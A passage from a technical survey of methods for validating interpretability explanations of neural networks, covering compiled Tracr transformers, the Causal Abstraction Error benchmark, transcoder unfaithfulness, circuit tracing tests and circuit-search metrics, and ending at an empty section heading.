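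One program sorts a list of different numbers by counting, for each one, how many numbers in the list are no larger than it. In the list (3, 1, 2), the counts are 3, 1 and 2, so the program moves the 3 to third place, the 1 to first and the 2 to second. In the compiled transformer, the first attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it do the counting, and the second attention layer moves the numbers.

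To build the transformer, Tracr works out which steps of the program depend on which others and what values each variable can take. It translates each step into a ready-made block of weights, then arranges the blocks into layers. Each variable gets directions in activation space that nothing else uses, so the researcher knows the correct alignment map and can compare it with what an interpretability method finds.

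Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a linear map that compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, keeping the other weights fixed. They trained the map so that the compressed network would match both the original's output and its activations in every layer. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The original used a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number.

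It is debatable whether this is a different mechanism. The compressed network seems to perform the same steps in the same order, and an alignment map that reads the position from a single number might still match it to the program. But the compiler's map no longer fits, so the researchers no longer have the exact answer that made the compiled network useful.

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". If a method fails on such simple networks, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones, but success doesn't show that it works on networks that learned their own solutions. InterpBench, covered in a later section, uses networks trained to have a known structure.

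### Ten systems with correct and broken explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, extend the idea beyond neural networks. Their benchmark contains ten simulated systems, each with a widely accepted explanation, a hand-built map between the two levels, and one or more deliberate errors:

| System | Accepted explanation | Example of an error |
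|---|---|---|
| Gas of 128 simulated particles | Ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | Wrong exponent for temperature |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka–Volterra equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Particles diffusing along a line | Heat equation in one dimension | No diffusion |
| Vibrating lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | Diffusion 10 times too strong |
| Magnetic spins of simulated atoms | Ising model, a standard model of magnets | Coupling twice as strong |
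| Transformer compiled with Tracr | Program that ranks three numbers | Ranks reversed |
| Genes in a fly embryo | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | The signal switches the gene off |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Arithmetic on whole numbers | Internal carry inverted, then corrected |
| Transistor voltages | Logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 microprocessor | Logic gates or processor instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

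The team scored more than thirty metrics on these pairs. Some compare outputs, one by one or as distributions. Some compare how strongly each input affects the output, and others test whether the explanation's variables can be decoded from the system's internal state. The rest use interventions. The team rescaled every metric so that 0 meant no error and 1 meant the maximum error. They wanted each metric to score a correct explanation at 0.10 or below and a broken one at 0.15 or above.

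Many metrics applied to only a few of the systems. Several others, including some based on information theory, assigned high error to correct explanations because they were sensitive to details of the data unrelated to the mechanism. The metrics based on causal abstraction applied most widely and were best at separating correct explanations from broken ones.

### Causal Abstraction Error

The metric that performed best was one the team had designed, called Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It measures how far the commuting square described earlier is from commuting. For a single test, let j be an intervention on the high-level model H, let i be a corresponding intervention on the low-level model L, and let τ be the map from low-level states to high-level values. The error is

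D(Run(H under j), τ(Run(L under i)))

where D measures the difference between the two results, for example by squaring it. CAE is the average of this error over many randomly chosen interventions.

In one version, the program picks some high-level variables at random and gives each a random value. It then uses the map in reverse to find corresponding low-level values, sets them in the low-level model, runs both models and compares the results. Another version starts with random low-level values and translates them into high-level ones. A perfect explanation scores zero on both versions.

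CAE also tests whether low-level variables that the explanation leaves out affect the low-level model's result. In some runs, the program overwrites such variables with random values. They have no counterpart in the high-level model, so its prediction stays the same, and any resulting change in the low-level model's result increases the error.

Unlike IIA, CAE needs a complete map, but it can set a variable to any value in its range, not just values copied from other runs, and can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs.

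CAE also gives a graded score. In the gas simulation at low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure with a CAE of 0.023, and the Van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, scored 0.014. The ideal gas law's error rose steadily as the gas became denser, while the Van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density. Both had errors close to 1 at densities above 0.45, nine times the starting density. Méloux and colleagues describe the Van der Waals equation as slightly more faithful in most conditions, but at low density it was better only at predicting pressure, and the ideal gas law was slightly better for volume and temperature. Each score comes from only ten samples, so small differences may not mean much.

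### An explanation with a hidden leak

The team also built six small systems with errors that are hard to detect from ordinary behaviour. In one, called the XOR leak, every variable is 0 or 1. The explanation is that the input x sets an intermediate variable m, which sets the output y. It leaves out two other variables, a and b, because they supposedly have no effect.

In the correct version, y = m = x. In the broken version,

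y = m OR (a XOR b)

Both a and b are 0 in ordinary runs, so a XOR b is 0 and y always equals m. Comparing outputs therefore doesn't reveal the leak. IIA doesn't reveal it either, because if the researcher copies m from another run, a and b are still 0 and y takes the new value of m, as predicted. Ablating a and b would also miss the leak, because zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling would all replace their usual value of 0 with 0.

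CAE can find the leak because it gives a and b random values. When m is 1, the output is 1 whatever a and b are. When m is 0, there are four possibilities:

| a | b | a XOR b | Actual output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program has to change a and b independently, since setting both to 1 has no effect. If all the values are equally likely, m is 0 half the time and a differs from b half the time, so a quarter of these tests expose the leak.

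### Which metrics caught which errors

The table describes all six errors and gives the reported results for IIA, for CAE without the random changes to left-out variables, and for the full CAE:

| Error | What the system does | What the explanation claims | IIA | CAE without left-out variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden resource | A left-out resource can change the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
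| XOR leak | y = m OR (a XOR b) | y = m | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| False intermediary | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Unreachable state | y depends on whether m is at least 2, but m is only ever 0 or 2 | y depends on whether m is at least 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
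| Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Only the full CAE caught all six. None of the metrics based on outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information theory did so consistently.

This is good evidence for testing the variables that an explanation leaves out, but the comparison with IIA is less clear. IIA missed the wrong intermediate value because it doesn't fix the units. Suppose a researcher copies m from a run with x = 2. The system then has m = 4 and the explanation has m = 6, but both output 7. CAE catches the error by setting m to the same number in both. If that number is 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. But if the map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the explanation would be exactly right. The error is in the map and not in the sequence of steps, so someone who cares only about the steps might not mind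 that IIA misses it.

Two other IIA results are surprising. By the usual definition, IIA should catch the missing link. Suppose x = 1 in the current run, so m = 3 and y = 5, and the researcher copies in m = 5 from a run with x = 2. The system's output changes to 8, but the explanation still predicts 5 because it has no link from m to y. The benchmark's program may not have tested this swap, since m affects nothing in the explanation.

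Conversely, IIA should miss the unreachable state, because swaps between ordinary runs can only set m to 0 or 2, and the two versions agree at both values. Random noise in the experiment may sometimes have moved m to another value. Working through the equations by hand still gives IIA two successes, but they are the false intermediary and the missing link.

The benchmark's definition of success is also fairly generous. The team computed each metric 100 times on the correct version and 100 times on the broken one, and counted an error as caught if the two sets of scores differed significantly. A researcher studying a real network has only one explanation and no correct version to compare it with.

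### How many tests it takes to find a rare error

An explanation might be wrong in only a small fraction of cases. If it fails a fraction p of the tests, the chance that n independent tests all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the researcher needs this to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

It takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of finding an error that shows up in one test in 10. It takes 299 if the error shows up in one test in 100, and 2,995 if it shows up in one test in 1,000.

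Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship with nine compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 numbers. The smallest number should get rank 0, but the broken explanation gave it the highest rank whenever it came first. For (1, 3, 2), the correct ranks are 0, 2 and 1, but the broken explanation gave the first number rank 2. In a random list of ℓ different numbers, the smallest comes first with probability 1/ℓ. As expected, the number of tests required rose in proportion to the length of the list.

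The team estimates this number as 2.5ℓ. Direct calculation gives 2.2ℓ for lists of 2 numbers and 2.9ℓ for lists of 15, approaching 3ℓ as lists get longer. Their estimate is therefore a reasonable average for the lengths they tested but slightly too low for long lists.

The number of interventions needed to find an error depends on how rare the error is among all possible interventions. It does not depend directly on the size of the network, although each intervention takes longer on a larger one. For most systems in the benchmark, 30 interventions were enough for CAE to detect nearly every broken explanation. But 30 interventions have a 95% chance of finding an error only if it appears in at least 9.5% of possible interventions. The result mostly shows that the benchmark's errors are common, and 30 interventions would often miss rarer ones.

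By the same arithmetic, an explanation that passes all of 300 tests could still fail about 1% of the time. After 252 tests of one reduced digit-recognition network and 342 of another, Asiaee's betting method certified only that each agreed with the original network on at least 95% of swaps.

Concentrating tests on likely failures can expose rare errors sooner, but in one of Asiaee's experiments, favouring the neurons with the strongest outgoing connections raised the number of tests needed to certify 90% fidelity from 64 to 131.

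### Which variables count as left out

CAE requires deciding which left-out variables should have no effect, which can be difficult. In the equality network from an earlier section, the explanation leaves out the four g neurons, even though they carry information from the two equality checks to the output. When both pairs are equal, all the g neurons are 0 and the network correctly reports a match. Setting g₁ to 1 makes the output 1, which means "no match". CAE would count this as an error, even though the explanation is a valid constructive abstraction.

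The benchmark avoids this problem by letting researchers declare some variables internal, which exempts them from the test. In the adder, for example, the wires inside each logic gate are internal. This is easy to justify for a circuit people designed. In a trained network, a researcher would first have to know which neurons carry out a step of the explanation and which are irrelevant, which is much of what the explanation is supposed to establish. Someone could also protect a bad explanation by declaring inconvenient neurons internal.

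Most of the ten main systems have no left-out variables to test, so the two versions of CAE are effectively the same for them. One appendix lists the gene network and the adder as the only exceptions, but according to another, the adder has none either. The evidence that these extra tests help therefore comes mainly from the hidden resource and the XOR leak, both of which the team designed to need them. However, for the unreachable state, the extra tests sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation, which made the broken one harder to distinguish from it.

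### Limits of the benchmark

All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, meaning they always make the same prediction from the same starting values. The software can handle explanations that predict probabilities, but the published results don't test any. Some of the low-level simulations, including the gas, are random, so CAE can compare only the overall distribution of their results, not individual runs.

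The maps are a more serious limitation. Méloux and colleagues built every map by hand for a system they already understood, but someone studying a trained network usually has to search for one. CAE evaluates the explanation and the map together, so it can reject a good explanation because of a bad map, as in the case of the wrong intermediate value. It can also accept a bad explanation because of a contrived map, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how flexible such maps can be. Testing the left-out variables and changing several variables at once make it harder for a bad explanation to pass this way, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't prevent it.

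## Replacement models that match a network by a different computation

The explanations in the previous section were short enough to write by hand. Language models are too large for that, so researchers often train a replacement model. Training pushes its substitute layers to give the same outputs as the original layers while using few active parts. It doesn't require them to reach those outputs by the same steps, and in small examples they sometimes use different ones.

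### Transcoders

A transformer's attention heads and feed-forward layers each add their output to a running total that all later layers read. A transcoder is a wide substitute for one feed-forward layer. It reads the same input x as the layer and computes

a = ReLU(Wx + b), then ŷ = Va

Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of V is a fixed vector that the feature adds to the output, scaled by its activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error between ŷ and the real layer's output, plus a sparsity penalty that grows with the number or strength of active features.

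Before transcoders, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features but don't model how the layer computed them. Olah describes the switch to transcoders as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation, and thinks the field underestimated how big it was. Features that describe activations poorly may be hard to use, but a poor transcoder can describe a computation the network never performs.

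Transcoders often work well. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared them with sparse autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found transcoders at least as interpretable, sparse and faithful. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose feed-forward output is, by construction, the sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's features matched those vectors with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's. But ordinary feed-forward layers may not compute their output from a few active parts, and then there may be no such vectors to recover.

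In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues introduced this design for circuit tracing because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. The resulting explanation is shorter, but the replacement model has a different causal structure from the original.

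### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's toy case starts with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The coordinates are usually random numbers between −1 and 1, with some set to 0. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the right features, one for each ReLU. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that in one experiment it appeared 5% of the time. The transcoder now learned a feature that the true layer does not have, which responds specifically to p and writes p to the output.

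The memorising feature forms because it reduces the sparsity penalty. It handles p with one activation, while the correct features need three, one for each coordinate that equals 1. Olah found that memorising features form when the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength is high enough.

Some invented weights show the consequences for inputs with no negative coordinates. Suppose the memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 on p and adds its value to each of the first three outputs. The transcoder also needs features for the separate coordinates, but these have to stay off when the input is p. For the first coordinate, it could use ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with similar features for the other two. With all other coordinates at 0, the results are:

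| First three inputs | True layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | 1, 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

The transcoder is exactly right on p and on inputs with one positive coordinate and zeros elsewhere. If most of the data consists of such inputs, its average error will be small. It is wrong when two of the first three coordinates are positive and when p changes slightly.

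### Comparing Jacobians

A Jacobian is a table that lists how fast each output changes as each input changes, at one particular point. At p, the Jacobians of the true layer and the invented transcoder are very different:

| Output | True layer: sensitivity to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder: sensitivity to x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

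The transcoder and the true layer give the same output at p but compute it differently. The true layer's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's Jacobian has off-diagonal entries because all three inputs feed the same feature.

Olah therefore tried Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training penalty. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the squared difference is 6. Calculating the whole table would take far too much computation for a real layer, but a random sample is enough. The program picks a random direction v and compares how the two outputs change when the input moves a little in that direction. If each entry of v is 1 or −1, there are eight possible directions here. The squared difference is 12 for the two directions whose signs all match and 4 for the other six, so the average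 is again 6.

In the toy case, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. Olah calls this result preliminary and points out two limits. A transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases (the b in the transcoder's formula), which barely activate and so incur little penalty but still change the Jacobian. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a real layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one strong pattern and nine weak ones, and the weak ones are side effects that an explanation should probably leave out.

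Matching the Jacobian also conflicts directly with sparsity. Each active feature in a transcoder adds a matrix to the Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of the same vector. The true layer's Jacobian at p has three linearly independent rows, so no transcoder with fewer than three active features can match it. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues mention this constraint in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), where they compare Jacobians in an 18-layer language model. The match seemed to get worse as they made the transcoders larger. They did better with a design whose active units each apply a small matrix to the input instead of adding a fixed vector, although this work is preliminary too.

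### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

Olah argues that transcoders can differ from the original model only to a limited extent, because they have to reproduce its state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that agree on the contents of memory after each operation are probably the same algorithm. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, using a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

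Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ, as they do in four of the 16 possible inputs.

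A cross-layer transcoder with 32 available features per layer reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs. It used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these each respond to one of the inputs on which the expression is true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detect that one pair is equal and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. The transcoder therefore replaced a two-step calculation with a one-step lookup table. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

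Intervening on e reveals the difference. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both e and g are 1, so i is 1. If an experimenter sets e to 0 after the first layer, the real network gives i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The lookup table still gives 1, because it never uses e to compute i. Matching the state after each layer does not ensure that the computation is the same, because the transcoder can produce the second state without using the first.

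The usual sparsity penalty is lower for this shortcut. Each active feature's penalty is its activation times the length of all its output vectors joined together. On the same input, with every activation equal to 1, a two-step explanation could use one feature that writes e and g, with an output vector of length √2, and another that writes i, with length 1. Their total penalty is 2.41. A single first-layer feature that writes all three values has length √3, so its penalty is only 1.73. In general, the penalty for writing equally strongly to N layers is N with separate features but √N with one shared feature.

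Circuit tracing passes these amounts through a function that levels off as they grow, which further reduces the shortcut's relative penalty. Other designs limit the number of active features instead, so the additional writes add no penalty. An obvious remedy is to penalize each layer's output vector separately. One researcher who tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how the active features spread across layers.

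Both toy cases show that a replacement model can agree closely with the original and still compute its outputs differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no extractable circuit for one kind of behaviour in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its replacement model chose the same next word fragment as the original in 98.7% of cases, and the paper concluded that poor transcoders were not the reason it found no circuit. But the Boolean transcoder had perfect agreement and still left out the second step, so agreement alone can't rule out poor transcoders.

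### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also looked for this shortcut in real models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the paper measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next word. The contributions were fairly even across layers with ordinary transcoders, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

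The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if cross-layer transcoders worked as intended. Merging a chain of seven Copenhagen features into one also moves activity to earlier layers, without necessarily removing any real step. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different teams, so they may differ in other ways.

A case study is more informative. Gemma predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a common software licence. In ordinary transcoders, two groups of features appeared to combine to produce this prediction, one that promotes any form of "sell" and one that promotes present-tense verbs. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the team made these features' activations slightly negative, Gemma predicted "selling" instead, and the same intervention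 had a similar effect on a licence the team had made up.

The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these verb features. Its graph connected the prediction mainly to early features for particular words, which made the behaviour look like pure memorisation. The two graphs therefore support different predictions about how Gemma would handle an unfamiliar licence.

The steering results favour the ordinary transcoders, but they don't prove that Gemma normally completes the licence this way. The paper acknowledges that Gemma might use a lookup table, in which case the intermediate step would be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders. A more decisive test would block the information passing between two layers. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only amplifies what the earlier one wrote, but break if the later layer transforms that information into something new, as in the Boolean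 network.

### How circuit tracing tests its graphs

Circuit tracing produces a graph for one prompt at a time. Its nodes are mainly active features, and the strength of each connection is the source feature's activation times a weight. Because the graph describes the replacement model, with correction terms added and attention patterns fixed, Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features in that model.

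For example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate 36 + 59. The graph showed one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, because the answer stayed about the same size while its last digit became that of 9 + 9. However, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

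They also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graph over 20 prompts and recording the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original and compared the resulting shifts in activations. The shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

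Part of this agreement is automatic. If the graph has a direct connection from feature A to feature B, its strength comes from fixed weights, and the experiment adds A's output vector to the same running total that B takes as input. Ameisen and colleagues say that such connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Later effects are more informative, such as whether B then affects C and the output as predicted. The tests are also fairly coarse, because researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, use the layer where the effect is largest, and check only whether other groups move in the expected direction.

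Running the replacement model without correction terms is a harder test, because errors from earlier substitutes carry into later ones. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word fragment as the original 50% of the time, on a sample that left out easy predictions. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward layers it studied in an image generator. The new images kept the overall composition but differed in textures and small objects.

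A replacement that does well on individual layers can still be poor overall. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with simplified layers that keep only some of the original neurons active. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two variants of the simplified layers, but the transcoders distorted the model's final predictions, measured by KL divergence, substantially more than any variant did.

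Training directly for better predictions doesn't necessarily improve the explanation either. In a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe an attempt to do this with GPT-2. Further training reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. This score is the share of influence on the output that a graph can trace back to the prompt rather than to correction terms.

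### A replication on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a task that earlier work had partly explained. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with almost 590,000 features and examined those that most influenced the prediction for 1711.

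Many of the features were relevant but looked different from the known neurons. One of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year ended in 11, like a single entry in a lookup table. An unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and it seemed to respond more generally to pairs of opposites, such as "pros and cons".

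It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the transcoder. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which would favour features specific to 11, whereas the earlier study combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also measured only each feature's direct effect on the output and did not check the features by intervening on GPT-2. The replication shows that a cross-layer transcoder can find relevant parts of a known mechanism with little manual work, but it does not show whether the narrow features correspond to anything GPT-2 computes.

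Researchers have found similar lookup features for addition, such as one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Other work suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. According to the joint review, transcoders can "shatter" this geometry into many separate features. The replacement model then gives the right answer for each prompt but hides the general pattern.

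Lookup features aren't always an artefact, though. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature which reads two numbers separately can't respond to every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to other pairs. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. If the total is high enough to activate the feature for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be high enough for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. The original model's neurons have the same limitation, so the model probably needs some intermediate step of this kind too.

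### Does a different mechanism matter if the predictions hold?

In an online discussion of the Boolean example, one commenter said that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and reasonably suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. Similarly, Olah's main worry about unfaithful transcoders is that a different mechanism may generalise differently.

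One of the paper's authors agreed that such a test would be useful but thought faithfulness requires more. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other.

A simplified, hand-written lookup table for the Boolean network supports this point. It has four features, one for each input on which the expression is true. The feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the others use different signs. Their sum equals i whenever a, b, c and d are between −1 and 1, which includes all 16 original inputs. The table and the network differ only outside this range. On (2, −1, 1, 1), for example, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the table gives 0. A researcher who tried thousands of new inputs within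 the range would find no error in the final answer, but setting e to 0 would immediately expose the missing step.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more broadly that an explanation based on a replacement model is first an explanation of the replacement. If matching outputs are the only evidence that the explanation applies to the original, it can't support any distinction that outputs don't reveal. Circuit tracing has somewhat better evidence, because it also compares how the two models respond to internal changes.

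The disagreement is partly about which predictions an explanation must get right. The lookup table is enough to forecast a model's answers within the table's range, but finding out whether the model computes an intermediate result, or what removing a layer would do, requires an explanation with the right steps. The two ways of multiplying would also respond differently to damage partway through, so the commenter's standard would distinguish them if it covered altered models as well as new inputs.

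## Circuits in language models: fidelity scores and shared components

A circuit is built from the network's own components, so it avoids some of the problems of replacement models. But a search can still pick the wrong components, or the right ones with the wrong connections. Researchers check for this by comparing a new circuit with one already worked out, or by measuring how well the new circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but both checks can give badly wrong results.

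This work repeatedly uses two tasks from earlier sections. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it should complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Researchers had traced circuits for both tasks in GPT-2 small by hand, and later studies used these as reference circuits.

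### Overlap with a reference circuit

Overlap is the share of a reference circuit's components that also appear in a found circuit. If the reference has 10 components, the found circuit has 12, and 9 appear in both, the overlap is 90%. A stricter version divides the 9 shared components by the 13 that appear in either circuit, which gives 69%. Researchers can do the same calculation for connections.

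This structural check is crude. It compares lists of components, so it gives vital and marginal components equal weight, and it doesn't measure what they compute. It also depends on the reference being correct.

Before 2024, researchers often used overlap to judge automatic search methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP). Testing a connection directly means running the model again with that connection's activation taken from a corrupted prompt, which is slow when there are tens of thousands of connections. EAP estimates all the effects together:

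estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope of the loss on the clean prompt

EAP's estimate fails where the loss is flat. If an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss rises only when the activation falls below 2, the slope at 3 is zero. EAP then gives the connection no importance, although swapping in the corrupted activation would raise the loss. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a variant, EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts.

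*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested whether EAP's circuits, which overlapped heavily with the ones found by hand, also reproduced the model's behaviour. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the reference components had a faithfulness of 0%, which means it did no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. For Greater-Than, the equivalent circuit's faithfulness was 51%.

Missing connections can cause this. For example, the correct circuit might be a chain in which the input feeds component A, A feeds component B, and B feeds the output. A found circuit might include both components and every connection except the one from the input to A. All the components match, but A receives only the corrupted prompt's activations, so B and the output behave as they would on the corrupted prompt, and faithfulness is zero.

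Something similar happened when GPT-2 small had to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". EAP missed a connection essential to this task, from the input to the first feed-forward layer. It also selected many attention heads without any of their incoming connections. The program deleted these heads, because everything they received was corrupted, and then deleted whatever depended on them. When the search could keep only 100 or 200 connections, this step left nothing. The IOI result may have a similar cause. The IOI reference circuit leaves out feed-forward layers, so measuring overlap with it can't detect a missing connection to one.

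Overlap was a somewhat better guide to whether a circuit for one task would work on another. Across pairs of tasks, its correlation with faithfulness was 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. But most of that correlation came from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks. Overlap predicted little in the middle of the range. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming the category of an object had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit had only 0.20 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

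Comparing components still helps find omissions that don't show up in faithfulness scores. On the category task, a version of EAP-IG produced a fully faithful circuit, while circuits based on direct tests of each connection were much less faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests that the successful circuit may have left out heads that work against the right answer. A complete explanation should include those heads because they contribute to the model's behavior.

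### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

A circuit found by hand may be wrong, so overlap with it is limited evidence that a search method has found the right circuit. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. The networks that Tracr compiles from programs also have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, so a search method that works on them may not work on an ordinary network.

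The training builds on interchange interventions. The program makes the same swap in the network and in the intended algorithm, then penalises the network if the outputs differ. These swaps alone aren't enough, because they never change components that have no counterpart in the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components that hold 3x + 2, x and −x. If only the first has a counterpart, every swap in training gives the right output, because the other two cancel. But swapping only the component that holds x changes the output, so the chosen circuit is not the whole mechanism.

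Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping a component outside the circuit. They trained each network until it scored 100% on both ordinary interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the equivalent measure for these extra swaps. InterpBench contains 86 such transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The known circuit specifies which attention heads and feed-forward layers perform the task, but not how each one works internally. Components outside the circuit can still send a constant signal, because replacing a constant with the same constant has no effect.

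On 16 of these networks, a search method called ACDC clearly outperformed one that learns which components to keep. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. These results don't depend on circuits traced by hand, and they support the finding that EAP is unreliable.

More networks of this kind are hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 further programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight that were usable.

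### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

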